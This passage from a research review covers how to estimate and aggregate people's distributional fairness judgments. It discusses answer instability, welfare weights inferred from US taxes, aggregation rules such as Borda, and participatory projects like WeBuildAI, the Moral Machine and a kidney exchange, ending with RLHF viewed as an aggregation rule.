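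Even with a stability of 86%, single answers are fairly unreliable. The averages and their spread imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same participant to the same controversial pair differ about one time in five, so a survey that asks only once may record an answer the participant would not always give.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause of the instability. Dropping the fastest answers left stability almost unchanged, and answers that went against a participant's usual choice took longer on average, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. The number of features to compare wasn't the cause either, because one of the uncontroversial pairs differed in all five features and still had a stability of 99%. The best predictor was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that participant gave each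 feature, then scored the patients with these weights. On the controversial pairs, stability was higher when the two scores were further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This is roughly what the logistic noise model assumes.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same participant agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different participants. Two models of the same simulated participant, who applied a fixed list of rules without error, agreed on 89%. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that people may change how they decide between sessions. But random mistakes alone would also make two fitted models disagree more, and the simulated participants made none. A fairer baseline would be simulated participants who apply a fixed rule with as much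 noise on close decisions as the real participants showed.

Results can also look stable for a group when individuals' results are not. Krawczyk and Le Lec, in *How to elicit distributional preferences*, modified the equality equivalence test, which classifies people by their choices about payoffs for themselves and another person. The test assumes that concern for the other person depends only on whether that person gets more or less than the decision-maker. This assumption generally held, and the mix of types was similar to the original study's. The most common types were selfish people and people who care about both the lowest payoff and the total. But the mix would also stay the same if equal numbers of people switched in each direction, so only retesting the same people can show whether their types are stable.

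### Noise, several rules or no rule

People's answers may change for at least three reasons. People may have one rule and apply it with random mistakes. They may have several rules and choose among them depending on the context. Or they may have no rule for the question and construct an answer from whatever is in the questionnaire.

| Explanation | Same question again | Different wording | When shown that their answers conflict | Effect on the estimate of p |
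|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule with noise | Answers change mostly on close decisions | No systematic shift | People correct one of the answers | Scatter around the true p |
| Several rules | Answers are stable within a context | Same shift every time | People defend both answers | One p for each context |
| Constructed answers | Answers follow cues such as order | Shifts even if the change is irrelevant | People follow the latest argument or cue | Depends on the questionnaire |

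Noise does the least damage to an estimate of p. Suppose a judge maximises the product (p = 0), with logistic noise and a τ of 10. When offered (9, 1) or 3.6 for everybody, this judge picks the equal outcome 86% of the time, about as stable as participants were on the controversial kidney pairs. A researcher who asks once has a 14% chance of concluding that p is above 0.31. A researcher who asks many times, varying the equal outcome, will find that the judge picks each option half the time when the equal outcome is 3, which gives the correct p of 0. An early mistake does more harm when each answer determines the next question. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that researchers should consider how variable they expect answers to be before choosing questions this way.

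A judge who uses different rules in different contexts is a bigger problem, because more data doesn't help. Suppose a judge never errs but uses a p of 0.5 for transfers and −2 for wage settlements, roughly the gap in the Finnish survey. The judge considers (9, 1) as good as 4 for everybody in the first context and 1.41 in the second. If both contexts offer the same range of equal outcomes and 60% of the questions concern transfers, the p that mispredicts the fewest answers is 0.5. If 60% concern wages, it is −2. The estimate jumps from one rule to the other as the mix changes, rather than settling on a compromise. Where the rules disagree, the judge also looks very noisy, although the answers are perfectly predictable once we know the context.

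If people construct their answers, the researcher's choices can determine p. A respondent with no view on the trade-off might be shown (9, 1) beside a list of equal outcomes and switch to the equal outcome halfway down the list. A list from 1 to 5 would then give a switching point of 3, which implies p = 0, and a list from 3 to 5 would give 4, which implies p = 0.5. Either result would be easy to replicate with the same list, so replication alone can't rule out this explanation.

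Noise best explains the kidney data, but people who construct their answers when asked would also hesitate over close decisions. Noise can't easily explain the Finnish gap or the change after respondents learned about tax rates, since both go in one direction. It also doesn't explain why most people reject both kinds of tyranny, as Cowell and colleagues found, because random mistakes around a power mean that allows one kind should leave most people accepting that kind. The hypothesis in the health studies that gave respondents feedback was that simple questionnaires push people towards equality and that more information reduces this effect. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that the results supported it, but the samples were small. The results suggest that people had not fully thought through their answers, although the feedback may have steered them.

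An experiment could separate the three explanations by asking the same people two versions of a question, each on several days. Suppose answers to the same version differ 20% of the time. If answers to different versions also differ 20% of the time, noise is enough to explain the changes. If they differ 45% of the time, the wording also has an effect. Researchers could then vary details that nobody considers relevant to fairness, such as the order of the options or the range of the list. If these details shift the answers as much as a change from taxes to wages does, people are probably constructing their answers when asked. If only morally relevant changes shift the answers, the researcher should estimate a separate p for each context.

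## Whose judgments count when people and governments disagree?

Data alone can't settle whose judgments should count, because any method of combining conflicting judgments already gives some people's views more influence than others'. But researchers can measure the disagreements. In the United States, the welfare weights implied by taxes seem to favour the poor less than the public's own weights do, and citizens also disagree among themselves about what is fair.

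### Working back from the tax schedule

Economists use the inverse-optimum method to infer a government's weights. They assume that its tax schedule is the best one by its own standards, then solve for the weights that would make this true. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) cites an early example, a 1977 paper by Christiansen that inverted Mirrlees's optimal-tax problem. Bourguignon and Spadaro's 2012 paper is one of many later ones. The method needs only the schedule and an estimate of how people respond to it, whereas the statistical methods for learning from officials' past decisions need a sample of comparisons.

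In *Efficient Welfare Weights*, Hendren (2019) used all US income tax returns from 2012 to estimate what it costs the government to make people at each income level one dollar better off. For low earners the cost is about $1.15, because they adjust their earnings to get more of the tax credit that tops up low wages. For the highest earners it is about $0.65, because lower tax rates lead them to earn more, and the tax on the extra earnings replaces part of the lost revenue.

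Suppose the government has $1.15 to spend. It can give a poor person $1 or give rich people 1.15/0.65 = $1.77. If the current tax schedule is optimal, the two options must be equally good, so a dollar for the poor person counts 1.77 times as much as a dollar for a rich one. If it counted for more, the government should already have taxed the rich more heavily. Hendren puts the ratio between 1.5 and 2.

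The assumption most likely to fail is that officials optimise at all, because a tax schedule results from the decisions and compromises of many governments.

The method also assumes that officials share the researcher's estimate of how people respond to taxes. If nobody changed their behaviour, giving someone a dollar through the tax schedule would cost exactly a dollar, and the weights would be equal however steep the tax rates were. If people responded twice as strongly as Hendren assumes, the costs would be roughly $1.30 and $0.30, and the ratio would be 4.3. Officials with different beliefs about behaviour could therefore choose the same schedule while holding very different welfare weights.

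The inferred weights are negative when a tax cut for some group would more than pay for itself. The government then seems to count a gain for that group as a loss, but it has more likely made a mistake, since the cut would benefit the group and leave money over for everyone else. In *A general theory of inverse welfare functions*, Bergstrom and Dodds show how to use such results to test for inefficiency and find reforms that make some people better off and nobody worse off.

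Hendren uses the weights as prices, so he doesn't need to assume that officials optimise. A project that gives the poor $1 and costs the rich $3 is wasteful whatever one thinks of equality, because the tax system could give the poor the same dollar at a cost to the rich of about $1.77. This seems the safest use of the weights, since treating them as the government's values also requires assuming that somebody intended them.

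### What Americans choose for other people

Capozza and Srinivasan (2024), in *Who Should Get Money?*, measured the public's welfare weights in two online experiments with 3,957 American adults. Most participants acted as judges with no stake in the outcome. They saw pairs of real people with after-tax incomes from $8,000 to $500,000, each of whom started with $1,500 from the researchers.

In each question, the judge chose between two transfers from a richer person to a poorer one. One always moved $500. The other could take $1,375 from the richer person and give $625 to the poorer one. A judge who finds these two equally good would take $875 more from the richer person to give the poorer one $125 more, and so values the richer person's dollar one-seventh as much as the poorer person's. Judges answered four questions for each of six pairs, and each question after the first depended on the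 previous answer. In all but one treatment, the researchers picked one judge at random and carried out one of that judge's choices, so the stakes were real, but any single choice had only a tiny chance of affecting anyone.

Capozza and Srinivasan then fitted a curve in which the weight on a person's extra dollar is their income to the power −a. The exponent a is the aversion over income defined earlier, which combines alpha with the declining value of money. Across all judges, a was 0.34. They write that a judge with this a values a dollar for someone with twice the income at 66 cents, but 2^(−0.34) gives 79 cents. A value of 66 cents corresponds to an a of 0.6, the top of the range they use when comparing the public with the government.

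| Source of the weights | Aversion over income (a) | Weight of a dollar for someone on $10,000, compared with someone on $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| US income tax schedule | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| US transfer policies | 0.27 | 1.9 |
| Public, low estimate | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Public, high estimate | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Weights inversely proportional to income | 1 | 10 |

The figure for the tax schedule comes from Hendren's estimates. Capozza and Srinivasan conclude that the public's weights are 3 to 6 times as progressive as those implied by taxes, and 1.1 to 2.2 times as progressive as those implied by transfers, measured by the ratio of the exponents. They calculate that a government with the public's weights would set an average marginal tax rate (the tax on an additional dollar of earnings) of 41% to 53%, compared with 28% now.

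Economists often use an a of 1, the value for a utilitarian who takes utility to be the logarithm of income. The public's value is well below that. The public seems to want more redistribution than the government provides but less than a standard utilitarian calculation recommends. Some judges may have thought richer people deserved their incomes.

The size of the gap between the public and the government is uncertain, because the public's range of 0.3 to 0.6 comes from only three of the eight versions of the experiment. It is reasonable to leave out four of the other five. Two compared everybody with the person on $500,000, which flattens the weights mechanically, one used hypothetical choices, and in one the judges could receive the money themselves. The fifth is harder to exclude. Its judges were impartial, but they saw income brackets instead of exact incomes, and their a was 0.07, slightly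 below the government's 0.10. For judges who saw exact incomes in the same wave of the study, a was 0.53, so a small change in presentation was enough to remove the gap.

Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) have a redesigned version of the experiment under way, registered under the same title. In it, 2,000 judges would choose between a transfer and no change, then answer the same questions again four weeks later. Some judges would also have to confirm that they preferred the incomes their choices would produce. The registry entry, *Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2* (2025), contained no results as of its last update in August 2025.

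### What the gap might mean

Capozza and Srinivasan interpret any *a* above zero as a wish for more redistribution than there is now. That would be right if redistribution were free, but Hendren estimates that giving the poor a dollar costs the rich about $1.77. Someone whose weights exactly match these costs would keep the current tax schedule, and someone with an *a* of zero would want less redistribution. The right benchmark is therefore the tax schedule's own *a*, 0.10.

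This also affects the finding that 65% of judges have progressive weights. Judges who count all dollars equally are indifferent in the opening question, which offers a transfer of $500 or one of $1,000. If they choose the larger transfer and then keep refusing to lose money, the method records that they count the richer person's dollar at 0.9 of the poorer person's. The answers cluster at 0.9, so some of the 65% may care only about the total. But 67% of participants in the second wave said in a survey question that they wanted more redistribution, so the progressive majority is probably real.

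The gap may arise because politicians listen more to the rich. Capozza and Srinivasan calculated how much influence each income group's views would need to bring the public's weights as close as possible to the government's, and found that the top tenth would need far more than the others. This would account for 44% to 58% of the gap. But because they chose the influence weights to minimize the gap, the result shows only that unequal influence could explain part of it. Weighting people by how likely they are to be registered voters made no difference.

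Distrust of government is another possible explanation. The judges moved money directly between two people and never had to trust the state with it. Researchers registered a series of surveys with about 11,200 Americans in the AEA RCT Registry for economics experiments, and they report there that many respondents chose to give poor families less money when the alternative gave these families more but also sent more to the Treasury. People like this may have progressive weights and still vote for low taxes. The tax schedule could then reflect what the public wants from its government but not how the public weighs people's gains.

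The public's weights reflect factual beliefs as well as values. About half of the link between judges' weights and their support for redistribution runs through other factors, mainly beliefs about whether inequality harms society and whether taxes on high earners damage the economy. A government with better evidence on these questions could depart from the public's weights without overriding anyone's idea of fairness, but a government that simply attaches more importance to the rich can't justify its departure this way.

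### Disagreement among the public

Judges also varied widely around the average. In the same experiments, 35% of judges gave more weight to richer recipients. The value of a was 0.24 lower for Republicans than for Democrats and Independents, and 0.16 lower for people with above-median incomes.

Some of these people may hold different ideals of fairness, not just different degrees of inequality aversion. In 2007, Cappelen, Hole, Sørensen and Tungodden estimated how common such ideals are. In the later experiment by Almås and colleagues, 80% of Norwegian spectators split the money equally when luck had determined the earnings, and 35% did so when merit had. If the two groups of spectators were otherwise alike, roughly 35% want equality in either case, 45% accept inequality only when people have earned it, and 20% accept some inequality even when it comes from luck. Capozza and Srinivasan cite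 the same experiment when they put the share of libertarians in the United States at 30%.

No p describes the 45%, and libertarian views can be even harder to turn into a welfare function. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) considers a judge who gives people more weight the more tax they pay. Under one policy, the state takes everything a person earns, so the person doesn't work and pays nothing. Under another, the person pays a fixed tax, however much they earn, and keeps the rest. The fixed tax can be set so that the person is equally well off under both policies, but this judge gives the person's next dollar more weight under the fixed tax because the person has paid more.

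The judge may therefore have a clear opinion on every small reform, even if those opinions don't fit any consistent ranking of whole tax systems. If a third of the public thinks this way, the average of everyone's weights on small transfers may not correspond to any welfare function.

### A pooled estimate that nobody holds

Pooling judgments can mislead even if every judge follows a power mean. Suppose half the judges add up utilities (p = 1), half multiply them (p = 0), and nobody makes mistakes. If they choose between (9, 1) and (4, 4), the first half will pick (9, 1) and the second half (4, 4). A researcher who treats all the answers as those of a single noisy judge will conclude that this judge finds the options equally good, and will therefore estimate p = 0.5, where the two tie, although no judge has this p.

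The researcher can detect the problem by varying the equal outcome. The judges who add prefer (9, 1) to any equal outcome below 5, and those who multiply prefer it to any below 3, so exactly half of the judges choose (9, 1) for every equal outcome between 3 and 5. A single judge with a p of 0.5 and a τ of 10 would choose (9, 1) 79% of the time against 3.5 for everybody, and 24% of the time against 4.5. The researcher can also ask each judge the same question twice, since the real judges always give the same answer and the single judge sometimes would not.

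The pooled estimate is worse than a harmless compromise. The next table scores three outcomes for a group of three people by each rule.

| Outcome | Sum (p = 1) | Sum of square roots (p = 0.5) | Product (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9, 121) | 134 | 16 | 4,356 |
| (1, 64, 64) | 129 | 17 | 4,096 |
| (30, 30, 30) | 90 | 16.4 | 27,000 |

Every judge in the divided society prefers (4, 9, 121) to (1, 64, 64), because it has both the larger sum and the larger product, but the pooled function ranks (1, 64, 64) higher. A government that followed the pooled function on the public's behalf would therefore go against the public's unanimous preference.

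### Ways to reach one function

A mixture model avoids this error. It assumes several types of judge and estimates p and the population share for each type. In the example, it would find two groups of equal size, one with p = 1 and the other with p = 0. Fitting the model requires several answers from each judge. The result describes the disagreement but does not resolve it.

Averaging the judges' powers is a crude way to resolve the disagreement. The average here is again 0.5, with the same result, and a single judge who cares only about the worst-off person would pull the average to minus infinity. Averaging the scores that judges give to outcomes has the advantage of never overruling a unanimous public, but the result depends on how the scores are written. Averaging power means gives (9, 1) and (4, 4) the same score, 4. In the economists' form, the two kinds of judge score (9, 1) at 10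 and 2.2, and (4, 4) at 8 and 2.8, so (9, 1) has the higher average. Each judge ranks outcomes the same way in both forms, so choosing between the forms requires comparing how strongly different judges feel, which is a version of the old problem of comparing utilities between people.

Capozza and Srinivasan use the median, on the theory that a democratic government follows the median voter. One extreme judge can't distort it, and it gives the majority's verdict for choices affecting two people, but it may not when more people are affected. For example, if three judges have powers of 1, 0.5 and 0, the median judge prefers (1, 64, 64) to (4, 9, 121), but the other two disagree.

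Voting on the outcomes does not always produce an answer either. The same three judges prefer (4, 9, 121) to (1, 64, 64) by two votes to one. They prefer (1, 64, 64) to (30, 30, 30) and (30, 30, 30) to (4, 9, 121) by the same margin, so each outcome loses to another. This is the kind of difficulty behind Arrow's theorem, and it arises even though all three judges are consistent and follow rules from the same family.

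Deliberation might reduce the disagreement before a vote. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups agreed unanimously on a high average income with a floor. But unanimity is itself a decision rule, and it gives every member a veto, which helps whoever loses least if the talks fail. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, expects less from discussion. He argues that writing different ideas of equity as formal welfare functions should make them clearer but may not end the disagreement.

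### Combining the rules needs a rule

Each of these methods is itself an aggregation rule, applied to judges' views instead of people's utilities. We could ask the judges which method they prefer, but they may disagree about that too. Combining their answers would need another rule, so more surveys can't end the regress.

One approach is to describe the political process. In *The Welfare of Nations*, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) model society's welfare function as a combination of individuals' own welfare functions, weighted by each group's political power. They estimate the function and its components from actual taxes on capital, consumption and labour and from public debt. The result describes whose judgments do count. If the rich have more power, the estimated function includes that advantage, so it can't be evidence that the advantage is fair.

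A procedure for deciding whose judgments count has to be defended on grounds other than those judgments. The case for one vote per person, for example, rests on citizens' equal standing, not on a survey showing that most people favour it. Even this leaves open who gets a vote. Capozza and Srinivasan's judges were all adults living in the United States, although taxes and transfers also affect children.

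The regress matters less when the choice of method makes no difference. A researcher can estimate the types separately and look for policies that every type prefers to the current one. In the divided society, every type would support replacing (1, 64, 64) with (4, 9, 121). The types disagree about whether (4, 9, 121) is better than (30, 30, 30), so an honest report on that choice would give the size of each group instead of a single p.

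## How have participatory projects combined the models they learned from stakeholders?

The best-known projects combined people's judgments by rules that the researchers chose. At an American food charity, a model of each stakeholder voted on where donations should go. A proposal for self-driving cars merged the opinions of 1.3 million people into one model, and a study of kidney exchanges turned survey answers into weights for patients. Only the food charity's stakeholders helped set the rule, by deciding how much voting power each group should have.

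### A vote among models at a food charity

412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh collects surplus food from grocery stores and other businesses, and volunteers drive it to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more evenly could mean longer drives. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building an algorithm for this trade-off with 23 stakeholders: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors.

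They built a model of each stakeholder's views in three stages.

1. They took the factors from interviews in an earlier study. The eight they used were travel time, the number of clients, the clients' access to fresh food, the income and poverty rate of the clients' neighbourhood, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations and the type of food.
2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. It scored a recipient by adding up the weighted factors, and allowed for random noise in the answers.
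3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own rule by assigning points to each factor. They then saw both models, with the cases where the two disagreed, and chose one to represent them.

Lee and colleagues tested both models on 50 new questions and reported the results for 14 participants. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of the answers and the handwritten rules 78%. Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model. One man kept his own rule because he thought policy should follow from principles instead of case-by-case decisions, although his rule predicted only 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%.

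For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings using the Borda rule. With 100 recipients, a model's top-ranked recipient gets 99 points, the second gets 98 and the last gets none. A dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points, along with how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

All but one of the participants thought a group's voting power should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors gave donors the smallest share, since they aren't involved once the food has left. Each group's share was split equally among its members, so a member of staff had about 15 votes out of 100, a person from a recipient organisation had 3 and a donor had fewer than 2.

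Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those that the staff had made.

| Outcome | Staff's choices | Algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 is maximally unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
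| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

A random choice among the available recipients gave a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm achieved most of the equality of a lottery while also favouring poorer areas. But this was a simulation on past data, so it doesn't show what dispatchers would do with a list of twelve suggestions.

Participants said that the process made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in the charity, and eight of them became more sympathetic to its difficulties. They said this to the researchers who had built the system with them, which may have encouraged polite answers. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. A staff member learned that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed.

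### Why the charity's algorithm uses Borda

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule because it is simple and tolerates errors in the predicted rankings. Anson Kahng, who also worked on the food project, and several colleagues proved the second point in a 2019 paper. They use the name virtual democracy for a system in which models vote in people's place. They showed that a Borda vote among somewhat inaccurate models is likely to give the same result as a vote among the people themselves, a guarantee that rules based on pairwise majorities lack.

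For example, suppose 60 voters rank five recipients in the order A, B, C, D, E, and 40 rank them B, C, D, E, A. A beats every other recipient 60 to 40 in pairwise votes, so a majority rule picks A. Borda picks B, which gets 340 points to A's 240.

Now suppose the models are slightly wrong. The 60 voters place A just above B, a close decision that the models get wrong for 18 of them. The other 40 place B far above A, and the models get that right. B then beats A by 58 to 42 in the predicted votes, so the majority rule switches from A to B. Borda still picks B, now by 358 points to 222.

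Swapping two adjacent options in a person's ranking changes each option's Borda score by only one point, but it reverses that person's vote in a pairwise majority between them. Models are most likely to confuse adjacent options, because people's own answers vary on close decisions. Random errors also matter less as more people take part. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a bound on the error of an estimated Borda score, and this bound shrinks as the number of users grows.

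Neither argument covers errors that all the models share. If every model omits a factor that matters to people, adding voters doesn't help. A robust result isn't necessarily fair either. In the example, 60 of the 100 voters rank A first, but Borda reliably selects a different recipient.

### One model for 1.3 million voters

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 18 million answers to the self-driving dilemmas on the Moral Machine website. The proposed system learns a model of each voter from that voter's answers and then summarises all the models in a single one. When a car faces a dilemma, the summary model predicts how the population would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the system only if every technical way of avoiding the accident had failed and the law left the choice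 open.

They also prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once the summary model exists. The model gives each option a typical score, and individual voters' scores scatter around it. If A's typical score is higher than B's, a ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. A rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking therefore cannot select B and leave out A. Borda, simple plurality and most other familiar rules meet these conditions, so they all select the option with the highest typical score.

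But this only moves the choice to an earlier step, because summarising the voters already combines them. Suppose two voters prefer option A by 1 point each and a third prefers B by 5 points. A summary that averages their scores favours B, so every common voting rule applied to the summary will choose B. A majority vote over the three individual models would choose A by two to one.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning and summarising steps on simulated voters, with good results, before building the system from the real data. Such tests measure how well a summary reproduces the voters' preferences, but not whether the voters would accept this way of combining them. The Moral Machine website was originally meant only to describe how people decide, but *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that three of the researchers behind the experiment also proposed settling dilemmas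 by vote.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets may allow the same number. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, and two patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the other two, and someone has to decide which.

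Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, surveyed members of the public recruited on Mechanical Turk. They asked 100 people to each name four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The most popular were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers gave each of these two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people compared all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients. The healthy 30-year-old who drank little won 94% of the comparisons, the healthy 70-year-old who drank little won 56%, and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 44%.

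This project estimated one weight per type of patient from everyone's answers, rather than modeling each respondent separately. A type with nine times the weight of another is chosen in 90% of comparisons between the two. Among the sets of swaps that produce the most transplants, the algorithm picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight, so it never gives up a transplant to favor a preferred patient.

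Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much society gains by treating them. Suppose a tie is between treating two patients with weights of 9 and 1 and treating two with weights of 4 each. The first pair has the higher total, 10 against 8. But the logarithms of the weights fit the survey answers equally well, and if we add those instead, the second pair has the higher total, 2.8 against 2.2. Respondents only compared one patient with another, so their answers don't show which pair they would choose.

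This objection mattered little in practice in the simulations. Freedman and colleagues found that the exact weights hardly mattered beyond the order in which they ranked the patients, perhaps because most ties come down to swapping one patient for another. But using the weights at all greatly changed the chances of patients whose combination of blood types makes them hard to match. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve doctors, policymakers and participants.

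### What it would take to infer the rule as well

All three projects learned what people prefer, but most of the way they combined those preferences came from the researchers.

| Project | What participants supplied | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Food donations | Factors, comparisons, handwritten rules, the groups' voting power | The Borda rule, averaging the proposed voting shares, equal votes within each group |
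| Self-driving cars | Comparisons | The summary model and the conditions on the voting rule |
| Kidney exchange | Attributes, comparisons | Pooling the answers, adding up the weights, using them only for ties |

The Borda rule has consequences that the stakeholders might not have wanted. It converts each ranking into evenly spaced points and adds them up, which amounts to utilitarianism with only rankings as input. With three recipients and two voters of equal power, a recipient that gets 2 points from one voter and none from the other ties with a recipient that gets 1 point from each. A rule with any aversion to inequality between the voters would rank the second recipient higher.

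The result can also depend on which other recipients are on the list. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks three recipients a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, so b wins with 3 points to a's 2. If c is closed that day, a and b tie with 1 point each, although neither voter has changed how they rank a against b.

To infer the rule, the researchers would also have needed judgments about which options are best for the group. They could have shown participants the models' scores and asked which decision was better for the charity as a whole. For example, one recipient might score 9 with the staff and 1 with the volunteers, while another scores 4 with both. Nobody collected such judgments, so Pardeshi and colleagues had to simulate them when they reused the food data.

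The scores would also need a common unit and a meaningful zero, which models learned from comparisons lack. The researchers could avoid this problem with less effort by applying several rules to past donations, finding the cases where the rules pick different recipients, and asking participants which pick they prefer. This might also have made the participants' approval of Borda more informative. They learned how the rule worked and liked it, some because it seemed democratic, but three had difficulty thinking of an alternative.

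### How much the rule matters

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compared ways of combining people's preferences on four datasets. The first three were the food charity's comparisons, the Moral Machine's comparisons, and kidney data from the study in which people answered the same questions repeatedly. The fourth, Community Alignment, contains choices that people in five countries made between responses written by language models. For each dataset, they estimated every participant's preferences separately.

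One rule maximises the sum of everyone's utility. Another is a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each decision and does what that person would do, so nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The next table compares the total utility under the two rules, on a scale where zero means doing no better than choosing between the options at random. It also shows the average majority margin, which is higher where people agree more, and how often the individual models correctly predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

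| Data | Average majority margin | Utility lost by random dictatorship | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss from letting a random dictator decide falls as agreement rises, because the dictator is more likely to side with the majority. If 90% of people want one option and all care equally, following the majority satisfies 90% and disappoints 10%, an advantage of 80 percentage points. A random dictator sides with the majority only 90% of the time, so the average advantage is 64 points, a fifth less. With a 75% majority, the loss is half.

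So the rule matters least for kidneys and most for self-driving cars. In the kidney and food data, participants mostly agree on which factors count in a recipient's favour but disagree on how much. In the other two datasets, they often also disagree on whether a factor counts for or against someone. Still, the 31% loss at the food charity is not negligible.

The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept only visitors with at least 100 responses, but the individual models still predicted only 60% of the choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Poorly estimated models differ partly by chance, which makes people look more divided than they are. The average visitor in Noothigattu and colleagues' data made only 14 comparisons.

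The comparison also judges the rules by the utilitarian standard, so no other rule can beat the utilitarian one. Someone who cares about equality might look at how evenly utility is spread instead. When people's choices are nearly free of noise, the random dictatorship spreads it most evenly in all four datasets. In Community Alignment, both rules leave some people worse off than if the responses had been chosen at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that guaranteeing each person a minimum utility prevents this, though it lowers the average because of a small number of people. Their study did not test Borda, so we can't tell from it how much the food charity would lose or gain by replacing Borda.

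### Majorities, missing factors and the power to object

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises the concern that a majority can dominate a system like Noothigattu and colleagues'. Suppose 70% of voters care only about one factor and 30% only about another, and the dilemmas vary evenly in both. If the system averages the voters' weights, the minority gets its way in about 26% of the cases where the groups disagree, slightly less than its share. If the groups want nearly opposite things, with weight vectors 150 degrees apart, the figure falls to about 12%. A majority vote on each case would give the minority nothing and a random dictatorship would give it exactly 30%, so designers who want to protect minorities need to choose a rule other than averaging.

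Setting the voting power of groups also offers protection, though it can create the opposite problem. At the charity, three staff members held 46% of the votes, and their models all stressed travel time and the date of the last donation. Lee and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how their method would work where opinions are polarised.

The models can only account for the factors they contain. In the kidney survey, 18 people thought a patient's dependents should count and five thought they should not, but the list included only the three most popular attributes, so respondents had no way to give priority to a parent of small children. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether more flexible models would change their results by adding squared terms for each factor. Ignoring these terms reduced total utility by at most 4%. But squared terms only change the shape of the relationship, so the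 test can't detect a factor that nobody recorded. To allow for missing factors, the food charity left the final decision to a dispatcher, who might know, as one staff member put it, that a certain place "loves peaches".

Unstable answers are a separate problem because a model may capture how a person answered on one day or in one format. In the repeated kidney questions, people changed their answer 6.9% of the time, so no model of an individual could predict more than about 93% of those answers. At the charity, the format changed the answers systematically. The comparisons made one member of staff think of daily operations and travel time, but she favoured poorer areas when she assigned points herself. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Having both models let her notice and resolve the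 conflict, which a single survey would not have done.

The people whom a system affects may also have little power to contest it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The county reported holding six community meetings about the project, along with other meetings. Yet no official document records that the county received, considered or rejected the concerns that researchers had documented with affected families.

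The food charity gave its participants more than this, because their models voted directly and they could see how each group had ranked a recipient. But the people who eat the food took no part. For privacy reasons the charity had no contact details for them, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues planned to include these clients in the next version, and to consider an open system in which people could join at any time and update their models. They also wanted participants to comment on the choice of factors and stakeholders, but they didn't mention plans to let participants replace the Borda rule.

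## Can an inferred aggregation rule be built into an AI system?

If developers know how much each person or group values each possible answer, they can in principle combine these values with a power mean, using the inferred p, and train the system to maximise the result. The main obstacle is that developers usually collect comparisons without recording who made them, and they can't tell from such comparisons which answer an inequality-averse rule would rank highest.

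### The rule that preference training already applies

Many developers adapt language models to human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to score each answer so that a larger gap in scores predicts a larger majority for the higher-scoring answer. The developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

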